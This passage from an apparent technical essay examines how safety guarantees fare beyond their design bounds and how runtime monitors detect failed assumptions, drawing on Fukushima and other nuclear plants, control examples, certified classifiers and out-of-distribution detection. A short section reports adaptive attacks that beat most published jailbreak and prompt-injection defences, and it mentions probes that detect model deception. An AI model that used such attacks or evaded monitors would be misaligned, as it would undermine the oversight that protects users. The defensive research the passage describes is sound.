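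The heights and ground levels below come from the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), and the design-basis heights from the American Nuclear Society's *Comparison of the Earthquake and Tsunami to Design Basis in Japan*. The counts of lost power sources come from Synolakis and Kânoğlu's *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (2015).

| | Onagawa | Fukushima Daiichi | Fukushima Daini | Tokai Daini |
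|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsunami height in the design basis | 13.6 m | 5.7 m | 5.2 m | 4.9 m |
| Height on 11 March | 13 m | 13 m | 9 m | 5.4 m |
| Ground level at the main buildings | 14.8 m | 10 m (Units 1–4), 13 m (Units 5–6) | 12 m | 8 m |
| Level of most diesel generators | 14.8 m | 2 m | 3 m | 8 m |
| Outside power lines lost | 4 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Diesel generators lost | 2 of 8 | 12 of 13 | 9 of 12 | 1 of 3 |
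| Outcome | Safe by 12 March | Three meltdowns | Safe by 15 March | Safe on 15 March |

"Safe" here means cold shutdown, with the cooling water below 100 °C.

People often contrast Onagawa with Daiichi because waves of about the same height hit both plants, but the wave at Onagawa stayed below the height its owner had assumed. Onagawa therefore shows the value of a wider bound, but it provides no evidence about what happens when a tsunami exceeds one. Its margin was also thinner than the table suggests, because the earthquake lowered the site by about a metre and left the ground only 0.8 metres above the water. Although the wave stayed below ground level, seawater came up through a pump conduit, flooded a basement and disabled two generators.

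Daini is more informative because the wave there was almost 4 metres above the design-basis height and the reactors survived. One outside power line and the batteries still worked, so operators could read their instruments and control the cooling while crews replaced flooded equipment. The National Research Council thinks the outcome could have been far worse if Daini had lost that last line.

The comparison is imperfect, partly because the tsunami was lower at Daini than at Daiichi, although the plants are only 12 kilometres apart. TEPCO, which runs both, suggests that the peaks of waves from different parts of the seabed overlapped more at Daiichi. Four plants are also too few to separate the effects of ground level, generator position and luck. A wider study, *The Fukushima disaster and Japan's nuclear plant vulnerability in comparative perspective* (2013), collected data on 89 coastal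 plants. Based on the plants that the tsunami hit, it concludes that the height of the site, the height of the sea wall, and the position and condition of the backup generators mattered most early in the crisis.

### The cliff edge at Daiichi

The damage at Daiichi depended on how high the water rose relative to the pumps and the main buildings. The seawater pumps stood at 4 metres, and their motors were too low to escape the wave. A tsunami somewhat above the design basis would have stopped the pumps and the generators they cooled. The main buildings stood at 10 metres, and if the water had stayed below that level, the switchgear and batteries inside would have remained dry. Operators would then have faced a serious emergency with their instruments still working, much as they did at Daini.

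Once the water rose above 10 metres, it ran into Units 1 to 4 through doorways, ventilation openings, hatches and gaps around cables. It collected in the basements, which held most of the generators, the switchgear that distributes their power, and the batteries. The plant lost nearly all its power within minutes. The generators backed up the outside lines and the batteries backed up the generators, but one flood could reach both. The last 3 metres of water therefore did far more harm than the few metres before them.

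Raising the generator alone was not enough. According to TEPCO, one of Unit 2's generators stood on the ground floor of a separate building, but it was useless because its switchgear was in the basement and flooded. At Unit 6, one generator and its switchgear both stayed dry. This generator was air-cooled, so it did not depend on the seawater pumps. It supplied Units 5 and 6, and both reached cold shutdown on 20 March.

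An engineer could have found this cliff edge without a better estimate of the largest tsunami, by going through the building plans and listing the height at which water would reach each item. The engineer would have seen that several layers of protection failed at almost the same level. The same method works for other shared dependencies. An AI company that made such a list might find that an agent's monitor, its emergency stop and the staff's alerts all stop working when one login service fails.

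### Two plants shaken beyond their design

Before the tsunami reached Daiichi that day, the earthquake had already exceeded another bound by shaking three of the plant's units up to 25% harder than they were designed for. The safety systems still worked as far as anyone could tell, though flooding and radiation later kept engineers from inspecting some areas. Other plants have survived shaking that exceeded their design limits by much more.

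On 16 July 2007, an earthquake of magnitude 6.6 struck about 16 kilometres from Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Japan, the world's largest nuclear plant. Choun reports in *Seismic Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* that the peak acceleration at Unit 1's foundation was 680 gal, or about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, against a design value of 273 gal. At Unit 2 it was 3.6 times the design value. All four reactors that were running or starting up shut down automatically, and an international team found no significant visible damage to safety equipment.

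IAEA's *Preliminary Findings and Lessons Learned from the 16 July 2007 Earthquake* (2007) attributes this mainly to caution at several stages of the design, which led designers to overestimate the earthquake's effect on the equipment. For example, Japanese rules required many parts to withstand a fixed multiple of the force in the ordinary building code, and this requirement was often stricter than the earthquake calculation. Although the foundations shook much harder than expected, the accelerations higher up in the buildings were close to those the designers had calculated.

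Equipment without a safety role had less margin. A transformer caught fire, and the plant had trouble fighting it. A broken fire-protection pipe let about 2,000 cubic metres of water into a building at Unit 1. The team also warned that some components might work normally but have hidden damage that would matter in a later accident. A system that survives one event beyond its design bound may therefore have less margin for the next.

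At the North Anna plant in Virginia, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake on 23 August 2011 produced a peak horizontal acceleration of 0.264 g, more than twice the design value of 0.12 g. Both reactors shut down safely, and NRC's *The North Anna Earthquake* (2012), by the US nuclear regulator, reports no damage to safety equipment. Bhargava, Heacock and Hendrixson (2015), in *Mineral, Virginia USA Mw 5.8 Earthquake of 2011*, give several reasons for this. They worked for the plant's owner, but the regulator accepted their assessment of the shaking:

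- The strong shaking lasted only about 1 second in the direction with the highest peak, and 3.1 seconds at most.
- In the range of frequencies that damages equipment most, the shaking exceeded the design by about 12% in that direction and 21% vertically.
- The calculated sideways force at the base of the containment building was 7% below the force from the design earthquake.
- In the 1990s, engineers had reviewed the plant for an earthquake of 0.3 g and strengthened some of the weaker components.

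Whether the earthquake exceeded the design basis, and by how much, depends on which quantity engineers use to describe it. Its peak acceleration was more than double the design basis, but the force on the containment building was within it. A bound should use the quantity that causes the damage, if that quantity is known.

The 1990s review also offers a practical way to learn what happens beyond a bound without waiting for an accident. For each component, engineers calculated the strongest shaking they were highly confident it would survive. For most components this was at least 0.3 g, and the review highlighted the rest. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, much of the margin became apparent only during the earthquake. In IAEA (2008), a follow-up team advised using realistic assumptions to measure such margins, because the original design methods may not suit heavier loads.

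Structures often have some reserve strength against shaking, because steel can bend and absorb energy before it breaks, but a live switchboard has no such reserve once water reaches it. Synolakis and Kânoğlu note that standards call for a safety factor of 1.5 on ground motion, and ask why the flood calculations for Daiichi did not include a similar or larger one, given how uncertain tsunami heights are.

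### A small control example

A simple system shows how size, duration and design interact. Suppose a machine's position $x$ should be 0 and is safe as long as it is within 3 units of 0 on either side. It starts at 0. At each step, a controller moves it back towards 0 by up to 1 unit, and then a disturbance $w$ pushes it:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x - \max(-1, \min(1, x)) + w.$$

If $w$ stays between -1 and 1, $x$ never exceeds 1, because the controller cancels the effect of the last disturbance and the next one can add at most 1. The system is therefore guaranteed to operate safely for $|w| \le 1$, with 2 units to spare.

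Now consider another controller that does the same when $x$ is within 1 unit of 0 but switches off when $x$ is further away. Inside the bound this never happens, so both controllers behave identically and have the same proof. Outside it they differ:

| Disturbance | Controller that keeps working | Controller that switches off |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1, for ever | Never passes 1 | Never passes 1 |
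| 1.2 at every step | Fails at step 11 | Fails at step 3 |
| 2 at every step | Fails at step 3 | Fails at step 2 |
| One shock of 2.5, then nothing | Back at 0 three steps later | Stays at 2.5 |

For the controller that keeps working, a disturbance of 1.2 at every step adds 0.2 units more than the controller can remove. The position starts at 1.2 and rises by 0.2 each step until it passes 3 at step 11. A tester who stopped after ten steps would report that the system tolerates a 20% exceedance. But a single shock more than twice as large does no harm, because the controller has time to remove it.

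The size of the largest disturbance is therefore a poor measure of what this system can withstand. If the disturbances all push the same way, the system can withstand them exactly when those in any $m$ consecutive steps add up to no more than $m + 2$, because the controller can remove 1 unit per step and the margin can hold another 2. This is the weakest sufficient assumption in the sense used for Seshia's traffic example, and it permits many disturbances that the original bound excludes.

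The condition also covers repeated shocks. The system can continue indefinitely if two quiet steps separate shocks of 2.5, but with one quiet step, $x$ reaches exactly 3 at the second shock and 3.5 at the third. Engineers who test such a system should vary the size and length of disturbances and the recovery time between them.

### Guarantees that limit the damage

Control theorists have a stronger form of guarantee for systems whose behaviour worsens gradually, called input-to-state safety. Let $h(x)$ be the distance to the edge of the safe region, so that a negative value means the system is outside it. In the example, $h(x) = 3 - |x|$. A system is input-to-state safe if, whenever the disturbances are no larger than $\delta$,

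$$h(x) \ge -\gamma(\delta),$$

where $\gamma$ is a function that is zero when $\delta$ is zero and grows with $\delta$. The system may leave the safe region, but only by an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance.

The controller in the example does not have this property, because a constant disturbance of 1.2 eventually pushes $x$ past any limit. Suppose a stronger motor lets the controller remove half of $x$ at every step, however large $x$ is. Then $x$ never passes $2\delta$. The system stays safe for disturbances up to 1.5, and a disturbance of 2 takes $x$ at most 1 unit outside the safe range.

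But this controller handles shocks worse. If ordinary disturbances of 1 have already pushed $x$ close to 2, a shock of 2.5 can take it to almost 3.5, whereas the original controller would have kept it at 2.5. The better choice depends on whether the likely exceedances are long and mild or short and violent. Every real motor also has a maximum force, so the stronger guarantee has a bound too.

A limit on $h$ is useful only if the harm grows with the distance outside the safe region. At Daiichi, a proof that the water would rise no more than 3 metres above ground level would have given little assurance of safety.

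### Programs that stop trying

Software can automatically produce designs similar to the controller that switches off. In reactive synthesis, an engineer specifies assumptions about the environment and guarantees for the system, and a tool constructs a program that satisfies "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold". Once an assumption fails, any behaviour satisfies this statement, so the tool may produce whichever behaviour needs the smallest circuit.

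*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. If 100 arrive, the system could stop serving any of them and still meet its specification. Serving them all a little more slowly would obviously be better, but under the specification both responses are equally acceptable.

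A program can even satisfy its specification by making the assumptions fail. Suppose it must answer every request at the next step, provided that requests keep coming and nobody repeats one before getting an answer. If the program never answers, its users can only repeat a request or stop sending requests. Either way they break an assumption, so the program meets its specification without doing any work. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises a win as long as no player gets injured, and then injures a player.

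Researchers have tried several remedies. *Synthesizing Robust Systems* (Bloem, Greimel and colleagues, 2009) proposes constructing the program with the lowest ratio of system errors to environment errors. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) describes a tool that ensures a weaker property. If the safety assumptions are violated a finite number of times, the safety guarantees are violated only a finite number of times. A program with this property may still fail many times before it recovers. A third approach, k-resilience, requires full correctness as long as no more than k violations occur between sufficiently long quiet periods. The repeated shocks in the control example follow the same pattern, with one shock allowed for every two quiet steps.

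More recently, *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* (2022) replaced true and false with degrees of truth, so that a minor violation of an assumption may cause only a minor violation of the guarantee. All these methods need someone to decide what counts as minor. Counting errors is simple, but it treats a late answer and a collision as equal unless the engineer gives them different weights. Violations of some assumptions are also hard to count, because if the environment must eventually do something, no finite wait proves that it never will.

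### Computing which deviations are safe

An engineer can also keep an existing system and calculate how far its environment may stray. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) does this for systems that move between a finite number of states. The expected environment is a set of permitted moves, and a deviation is any set of additional moves. The paper's tool finds all the largest deviations under which the system remains safe.

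One example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose overdoses killed several patients. It could fire either electrons or X-rays, and in X-ray mode a part called the flattener had to be in front of the beam. The expected environment is a nurse who chooses a mode, presses "enter", waits for the message "beam ready" and presses "b" to fire. If the nurse follows these steps, the models of the Therac-25 and its predecessor, the Therac-20, are both safe, so an ordinary proof would not distinguish the two machines.

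The calculation distinguishes the Therac-20 from the Therac-25. Both machines tolerate a nurse who presses "enter" several times, but only the Therac-20 tolerates one who selects electrons, moves the cursor back up and changes the mode to X-rays. After that change, the Therac-25 could fire before the flattener had rotated into place, a fault that caused real overdoses. The Therac-20 had a hardware interlock that prevented this, which the manufacturer left out of the Therac-25 to save money. When the researchers changed the modelled software to ignore the keyboard until the flattener was in place, the Therac-25 became as robust as the Therac-20.

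A system can have several largest safe deviations, and combining two of them may not be safe. In the control example, the machine survives a shock of 2.5 at step 1 or at step 2, but not at both. A single list of "tolerated deviations" would not show that the combination is unsafe.

The number of combinations limits the method. An environment with 5 states and 5 actions has 125 possible moves, and therefore more than $10^{37}$ possible sets of moves. Meira-Góes and colleagues avoid checking every set by treating the problem as a game against the environment, but the computation still grows exponentially in the worst case. The tool also considers only states and actions already in the model, so it can find a dangerous order of keystrokes but not the danger of a power dip that nobody modelled.

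### Certified image classifiers

The certificates for image classifiers are a useful contrast, because they specify an exact bound and imply almost nothing about what lies beyond it. Randomized smoothing is one of the main ways to produce them. A program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value in each copy, classifies the copies, and returns the most common answer. If the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer is $p$, then no change to the picture smaller than

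$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius $R$ is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

That is a small change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73, because each pixel has three colour values. Altering a single pixel can therefore take an image outside the certificate. A change of 1.16 spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels alters each value by about 0.003, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

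More noise gives a larger radius but also hides more of the picture, so the classifier makes more mistakes. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.99993. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the certified radius is then at most about 1.9.

The mathematics does provide a worst case beyond the radius. If the original probability is 0.99, the least that can remain for the correct answer after a change of a given size is:

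| Size of change | Lowest possible probability of the original answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1.0 | 63% |
| 1.16 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 25% |
| 2.0 | 5% |

The probability falls gradually, but the classifier's output can flip as soon as the probability drops below 50%. In practice, the output usually doesn't flip right at the certified radius. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who proved the formula in 2019, attacked certified pictures. They flipped the classifier's output for 17% of the pictures by altering them by up to 1.5 times the certified radius, and for 53% by altering them by up to twice the radius. A stronger attack might have succeeded more often, so these figures are lower limits on the failure rate.

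All of this concerns larger changes of the kind the certificate covers, but attackers have often made other kinds. In 2017, Brown and colleagues printed a colourful sticker that made a classifier label a banana as a toaster when the sticker lay beside it. A sticker that covers 1% of a picture can produce a change of nearly 39 by the measure above, yet anyone looking still sees a banana. Other researchers fooled classifiers, including ones trained to resist small pixel changes, just by rotating or shifting pictures.

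In 2020, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein went further and attacked the certificate itself. They added smooth shadows and colour shifts that people barely notice but that are far larger than the certified radius. The classifier mislabelled the altered picture and still produced a strong certificate for it. The certificate was mathematically correct, since small further changes would not alter the wrong answer, but it would mislead a user who took it as a sign that the picture was normal. At the nuclear plants, by contrast, staff could see that the ground had shaken or that water had come in.

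### Systems outside what they trained on

Most AI systems have no certificate, only good results on situations like those in their training or tests. Even excellent performance there may not extend far beyond them. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, learned mainly by playing against itself. Researchers trained an opponent to find its weaknesses, and by 2023 this opponent was winning more than 97% of games against strong versions of KataGo. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, a threat KataGo did not detect. Human amateurs beat the same opponent easily, as did other Go programs when this trick did not work on them.

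In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to repair the weakness, including repeated training against new attackers and a different type of neural network. Some of the repairs stopped known attacks, but none withstood an opponent trained against the repaired program. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring. Adding examples had moved the boundary of what the program could handle without removing the underlying weakness.

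Language models have shown the same pattern. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompts that make a model break its rules or obey instructions hidden in a document. The original papers had tested these defences against only a fixed set of attacks, and most reported that the attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

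These results concern particular programs, and newer ones may do better, but the test methods remain useful. A developer can reserve some types of disturbance that nobody uses in training or design, then increase each one until the system fails. This shows how steeply performance falls as known types of disturbance grow. Another team, with full knowledge of the defences, can then search for failures, which may reveal types of disturbance that the developer never considered. Neither method gives a probability of failure for every way the environment could exceed the bound, but a system that fails at the first unfamiliar test needs a much better fallback than one that slows down and recovers.

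## Monitoring whether the assumptions still hold

Knowing how a system behaves outside its bounds helps little if nobody notices that it has left them. A runtime monitor checks during operation whether assumptions or safety conditions still hold. It has to observe the assumed quantity, or a proxy for it, and raise an alarm early enough for someone to act.

A monitor must detect a problem early enough to leave time to respond before harm occurs. In the Spanish blackout, even a perfect alarm at the start of the final collapse would have come far too late for the gas plant that needed an hour and a half to start. When the response is slow, the monitor has to measure something that changes early.

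A monitor can check for a broken assumption or for imminent harm. On a delivery robot, one monitor might check whether the wheels still grip the floor, and another whether the robot is about to hit someone. The grip monitor can give more warning, but this kind of monitor covers only assumptions that someone listed, and it also goes off when the robot has enough margin to cope. The collision monitor can catch dangers that nobody listed, though it may leave little time to react.

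Many monitors for language models watch for harm. For example, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, can detect behaviours such as deception and sycophancy. Even a perfect deception probe may not raise an alarm when an honest model is working under conditions its developers never tested.

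Seshia's method for deriving assumptions requires that the system can check them while it runs. Four published methods differ in what they check:

| Method | What it takes in | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Direct check | A measurement and a stated limit | Yes or no |
| Combined confidence | Readings that bear on several assumptions | A probability that the guarantee applies |
| Re-estimated bound | Recent measurements of the disturbance | A new bound and a new set of safe states |
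| Adaptive conformal inference | Past predictions and their outcomes | A range for the next outcome, which widens after errors |

### Checking a stated limit

The simplest monitor compares a measurement with the limit used in the proof. In *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016) built one for a simulated robot that drives towards a moving obstacle. They first used a model checker, a program that explores every possible behaviour of a model, to verify that the robot stops in time as long as the obstacle is no faster than the robot assumes.

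The diagram of the method gives example values. The robot's assumed maximum is 0.2, and the environment modelled at design time never exceeds 0.15, so the proof holds. In operation the maximum is 0.25, so the monitor detects that the assumption is false and the robot brakes. The proof guarantees only that the robot will be stationary in any collision, so the obstacle could still run into it.

The monitor works only up to a certain obstacle speed. Suppose the robot drives at 0.5 metres per second and brakes steadily to a stop in 2 seconds, covering 0.5 metres. An obstacle approaching at speed $v$ covers $2v$ metres in that time, so the robot has to start braking when the obstacle is at least $0.5 + 2v$ metres away. That is 0.9 metres for an obstacle at 0.2 metres per second, 1 metre at 0.25 and 2.5 metres at 1. If the robot reacts only to obstacles within 1.5 metres, it can stop in time for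 speeds up to 0.5 metres per second, so the guarantee still depends on a speed bound, which the monitor has raised from 0.2 to 0.5.

The simulations showed the same pattern. The robot always assumed that the obstacle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, while the researchers varied the obstacle's real top speed and the distance at which the robot reacted. The robot hit even slow obstacles when this distance was too short, and it hit obstacles that were too fast even when the distance was long. Still, it was safe in more environments than the proof covered.

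Direct checks can also fail because of measurement errors. If the speed sensor can be wrong by 0.03 metres per second, an obstacle moving at 0.22 may appear to move at 0.19. The designer can set the alarm at 0.17 to allow for this, but this will cause more false alarms. A slow obstacle may also speed up just after the robot measures it.

### Combining confidence in several assumptions

Some assumptions involve quantities that no sensor measures directly. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, split the assumption behind a proof into parts that can be monitored separately. Each monitor estimates the probability that its part holds. The developers calibrate these estimates on past data, so that assumptions given 80% confidence hold about 80% of the time. They then combine the estimates according to the logic of the proof.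 If the proof needs two independent assumptions, with confidences of 90% and 80%, the combined confidence is 72%.

One of their tests used a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from it. The proof needed two assumptions:

- The vehicle's position and heading are among those for which the proof succeeded. The vehicle cannot observe its position exactly, so the monitor keeps many guesses, weights them by how well they fit the sensor readings, and reports the weighted share that lies in the proven region.
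- The vehicle moves and its sensors behave as the model predicts. The monitor checks this against the last four readings. In about a third of the runs, a fin got stuck and the vehicle could not turn as sharply.

The researchers scored the monitors by AUROC, a common measure of how well a detector separates two groups. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect (*Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2025). At predicting whether the vehicle would stay safe, the two monitors scored 0.80 and 0.66 separately, and the product of their outputs scored 0.82. In a second test, with a simulated car that had to climb a hill, the separate scores were 0.70 and 0.67, and the product scored 0.78.

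Monitoring assumptions predicts harm only if a broken assumption usually leads to harm. One of the paper's theorems makes this condition exact. Let $e_1$ be an upper limit on the chance that a run of the real system stays safe when the model cannot reproduce it. Let $e_2$ be the same limit for runs that fit the model but break the assumptions. Then

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{assumptions failed}) \le e_1 + e_2.$$

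If the chance of staying safe after the assumptions fail has a low upper limit, an alarm about the assumptions is also a reliable warning of failure. That chance was 18% for the car and 6% for the underwater vehicle. A system with plenty of margin would not meet this condition. At the North Anna nuclear plant, a monitor of peak acceleration would have correctly detected that the earthquake exceeded the design value, but the reactors were safe.

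The combined confidence can be too high. Ruchkin and colleagues sorted the predictions into ten bands by confidence. In the worst band, the combined confidence overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in both tests. Calibrating the monitors more cautiously removed the overstatement for the underwater vehicle but barely changed it for the car, because one of the car's monitors became more cautious on average but less cautious when it was over 90% confident. The researchers therefore suggest using such a monitor as an early warning instead of letting it make the final decision.

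Shared causes of failure are a problem for assumptions, as they are for safeguards. The effect depends on how the proof uses the assumptions. Suppose a proof needs at least one of two sensors to work, and we have a confidence of 0.9 in each. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 0.99. If they always fail together, that chance is 0.9, and the chance of losing both is ten times as high as it would be if they failed independently. If a proof needs both sensors, assuming independence errs on the safe side, because it gives a 0.81 chance that both work when the true chance is 0.9.

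### Re-estimating the bound during operation

A system can also measure the disturbance as it runs and recalculate its guarantee. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, did this with a small four-rotor drone that was learning to fly up and down without hitting the floor or ceiling. The method works as follows:

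1. The drone compares its actual acceleration with the acceleration its model predicts. The difference is the disturbance at that height and speed.
2. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a smooth function with an error band, estimates the disturbance at every height and speed, including those the drone has not yet tried. The 95% error band becomes the new bound.
3. A program calculates the safe set, which contains every combination of height and speed from which the drone can avoid the floor and ceiling whatever the disturbance does within the bound.
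4. Inside the safe set, the learning program can fly as it likes. At the edge, a safety controller takes over.

A larger disturbance bound makes the safe set smaller. Suppose the drone is falling at 2 metres per second, and full thrust would slow it by 5 metres per second every second. If the disturbance can cancel 1.5 of those 5, the drone needs $2^2 / (2 \times 3.5)$, or 0.57 metres, to stop. If new measurements raise the bound to 3, it needs 1 metre. At that speed, heights between 0.57 and 1 metre are therefore no longer in the safe set.

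Recalculating the safe set takes seconds or minutes, which is too slow to respond to a sudden gust, so the drone runs a quicker check between updates. From its latest measurements, it estimates the probability that the disturbance at its current height and speed is still within the bound. If this probability falls below a threshold, the safety controller takes over, even if the drone is well inside the safe set.

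In one flight the drone began with a cautious disturbance bound of 1.5 metres per second squared in either direction. After 10 seconds it computed a new bound from its measurements, but with so little data the new safe set was too large. The quick check detected that the measured disturbances kept approaching the edge of the bound, and the safety controller repeatedly kept the drone away from the ground. An update based on 20 seconds of data produced a safe set between the first two in size, and the check did not have to intervene again. Re-estimating the bound can therefore weaken a guarantee as well as strengthen it, so it needs a separate check.

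In another flight, the researchers switched on a fan that blew at the drone from near the floor. The drone avoided the windy area with the quick check and hit the ground repeatedly without it. This is good evidence for the check but not for re-estimation, which the researchers had switched off for that flight.

The 95% applies to each combination of height and speed separately, so the bound is less likely to hold everywhere at once. The Gaussian process also assumes that the disturbance varies smoothly, but a disturbance from a sharp gust or an attacker may not. The calculation also quickly becomes too large as variables are added, and the drone's model had only two, height and vertical speed. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) describes recomputing the whole safe set during operation as infeasible for most realistic systems.

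### Adapting after each error

Adaptive conformal inference needs no model of the environment. Gibbs and Candès designed it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) for systems that repeatedly make a prediction and then learn the outcome. The system gives a range for each prediction, and the outcome should fall outside that range in only a chosen share $\alpha$ of cases, such as 10%.

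The ordinary version of the method looks at past errors and makes the range just wide enough to have covered 90% of them. This works if future errors resemble past ones. The adaptive version replaces the fixed $\alpha$ with a value $\alpha_t$ that changes after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. The step size $\gamma$ sets how quickly the method reacts, and a smaller $\alpha_t$ gives a wider range. With a target error rate of 0.1 and the paper's step size of 0.005, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes therefore offset the change from one miss, which pushes the long-run error rate towards 10%.

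If $\alpha_t$ starts at the target of 0.1, then after $T$ predictions the share of misses differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{0.9 + \gamma}{T\gamma} = \frac{181}{T}.$$

This holds however the environment changes, but after 100 predictions the limit is 181 percentage points, which is too large to rule anything out. The limit falls to 18 points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 after 10,000. A system that makes one prediction an hour takes about six weeks to make 1,000 predictions and about 14 months to make 10,000.

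A guarantee about the long-run average also doesn't limit misses over a short period. Suppose a storm begins when $\alpha_t$ is 0.1, and every outcome falls outside its predicted range. The system can miss 23 times in a row before $\alpha_t$ drops below zero and the method gives an unlimited range, which always contains the outcome but is useless to the user. If the predictions are hourly, that takes almost a day. The average miss rate can still end up at 10%, because calm weeks before and after the storm offset those misses.

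The tests also used long averages. Gibbs and Candès predicted how much share prices would fluctuate from day to day, and tracked the error rate over moving windows of about two years. With a fixed $\alpha$, the error rate sometimes moved far from the 10% target, as it did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method kept it about as close to the target as random variation allows. This is a clear improvement, but a two-year average can hide a week with a very high error rate.

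Later work has sought better short-term guarantees. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds the error rate over shorter periods and notes that the assumptions behind an earlier short-term result are unrealistic in practice. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes a variant that adapts faster, but its coverage theorem still applies only to the long run.

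To use the method as a monitor, an engineer can set an alarm for when $\alpha_t$ falls sharply, since this means that recent predictions have been worse than usual. But the method requires the outcome after each prediction, so it cannot help with an AI agent whose mistakes are discovered months later, or with a failure that can happen only once.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Developers often cannot express an assumption about a neural network's inputs as a number, so they check whether each input resembles the data the network trained on. This check, called out-of-distribution detection, tests the assumption only indirectly. Ruchkin and colleagues point out that it is unclear how far an unfamiliar image of a stop sign undermines a guarantee that a car will not collide with anything.

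*AP-OOD* (2026) tested detectors of unfamiliar text on Pythia-160M, a small language model. These are the results for the paper's own method:

| Unfamiliar text | AUROC | Error rate at the 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan | 0.88 | 88% |
| Reports | 0.68 | 91% |
| Covid | 0.92 | 40% |
| Clinical | 0.86 | 57% |
| Twitter | 0.99 | 1.5% |
| Mean | 0.87 | 56% |

For the last column, testers set the threshold so that the detector classifies 95% of one group correctly (researchers differ on whether this is the familiar or the unfamiliar group), then measure the share of the other group it gets wrong. A single score can mislead. On text from 4chan, an internet forum, the detector has an AUROC of 0.88 but gets 88% of the other group wrong at this threshold. A simpler detector, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to the text, had a mean AUROC of 0.78 and a mean error rate of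 59%.

Image detectors can do far better on some tests. In one comparison in *Vision Also You Need* (2026), a detector built on a multimodal language model had error rates between 0.45% and 1.63%. But *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) finds that several existing detectors are strongly biased towards particular datasets, so a low error rate on one test may not hold on another. None of these figures applies directly to AI agents, whose inputs include web pages, files and the results of their own commands. An agent encounters something new in almost every task, and most of it is harmless.

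### Why most alarms are false

Even a much better monitor raises mostly false alarms if the assumption rarely fails. Suppose an assumption fails in 1 of every 10,000 hours. The monitor catches 99% of these failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other hours. Over a million hours, the results are:

| | Hours | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The assumption has failed | 100 | 99 |
| The assumption holds | 999,900 | 9,999 |

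Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 in 100. Catching every failure would add one real alarm, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 in 10,000 would make about half the alarms real.

A second monitor could achieve this if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If the system responds only when both monitors go off, false alarms fall to one per 10,000 hours and the pair still catches 98% of failures. But if a tenth of each monitor's false alarms have a cause that affects both, such as glare on a shared camera, only about 1 in 12 of the pair's alarms is real.

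Whether this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. The single monitor raises a false alarm about every four days. The robot's owner may not mind if it just pauses for a few seconds, but an engineer woken by every alarm will probably start to ignore them. Even if only 1% of alarms are real, a failure is about a hundred times more likely after an alarm than before it, so an alarm can trigger a slower and more accurate check before anyone takes a disruptive step.

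Low false-alarm rates are also hard to measure. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* gives no detection rate at 1% false alarms for test sets with fewer than 100 harmless examples, because a single false alarm would exceed 1%. By the rule for failure-free records, 300 harmless examples without a false alarm show only that the rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below one false alarm per 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours without one, or more than three years for one system.

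AUROC does not reveal the problem, because it does not depend on how rare failures are. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends AUPRC instead when unfamiliar inputs are rare. AUPRC accounts for the share of alarms that are real. Testers have to calculate it with failures as rare as they are in actual use, since a test set that is half unfamiliar inputs will make any detector look much better.

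### Losing the instruments at Fukushima Daiichi

All these calculations assume that the monitor keeps working. At Fukushima Daiichi, the tsunami flooded the batteries of Units 1 and 2 along with their other power supplies, and the control-room instruments lost power. The IAEA reproduces the plant's emergency notification: "We cannot monitor the reactor water level in Units 1 and 2." The emergency procedures did not help, because their writers had assumed that operators could read the instruments.

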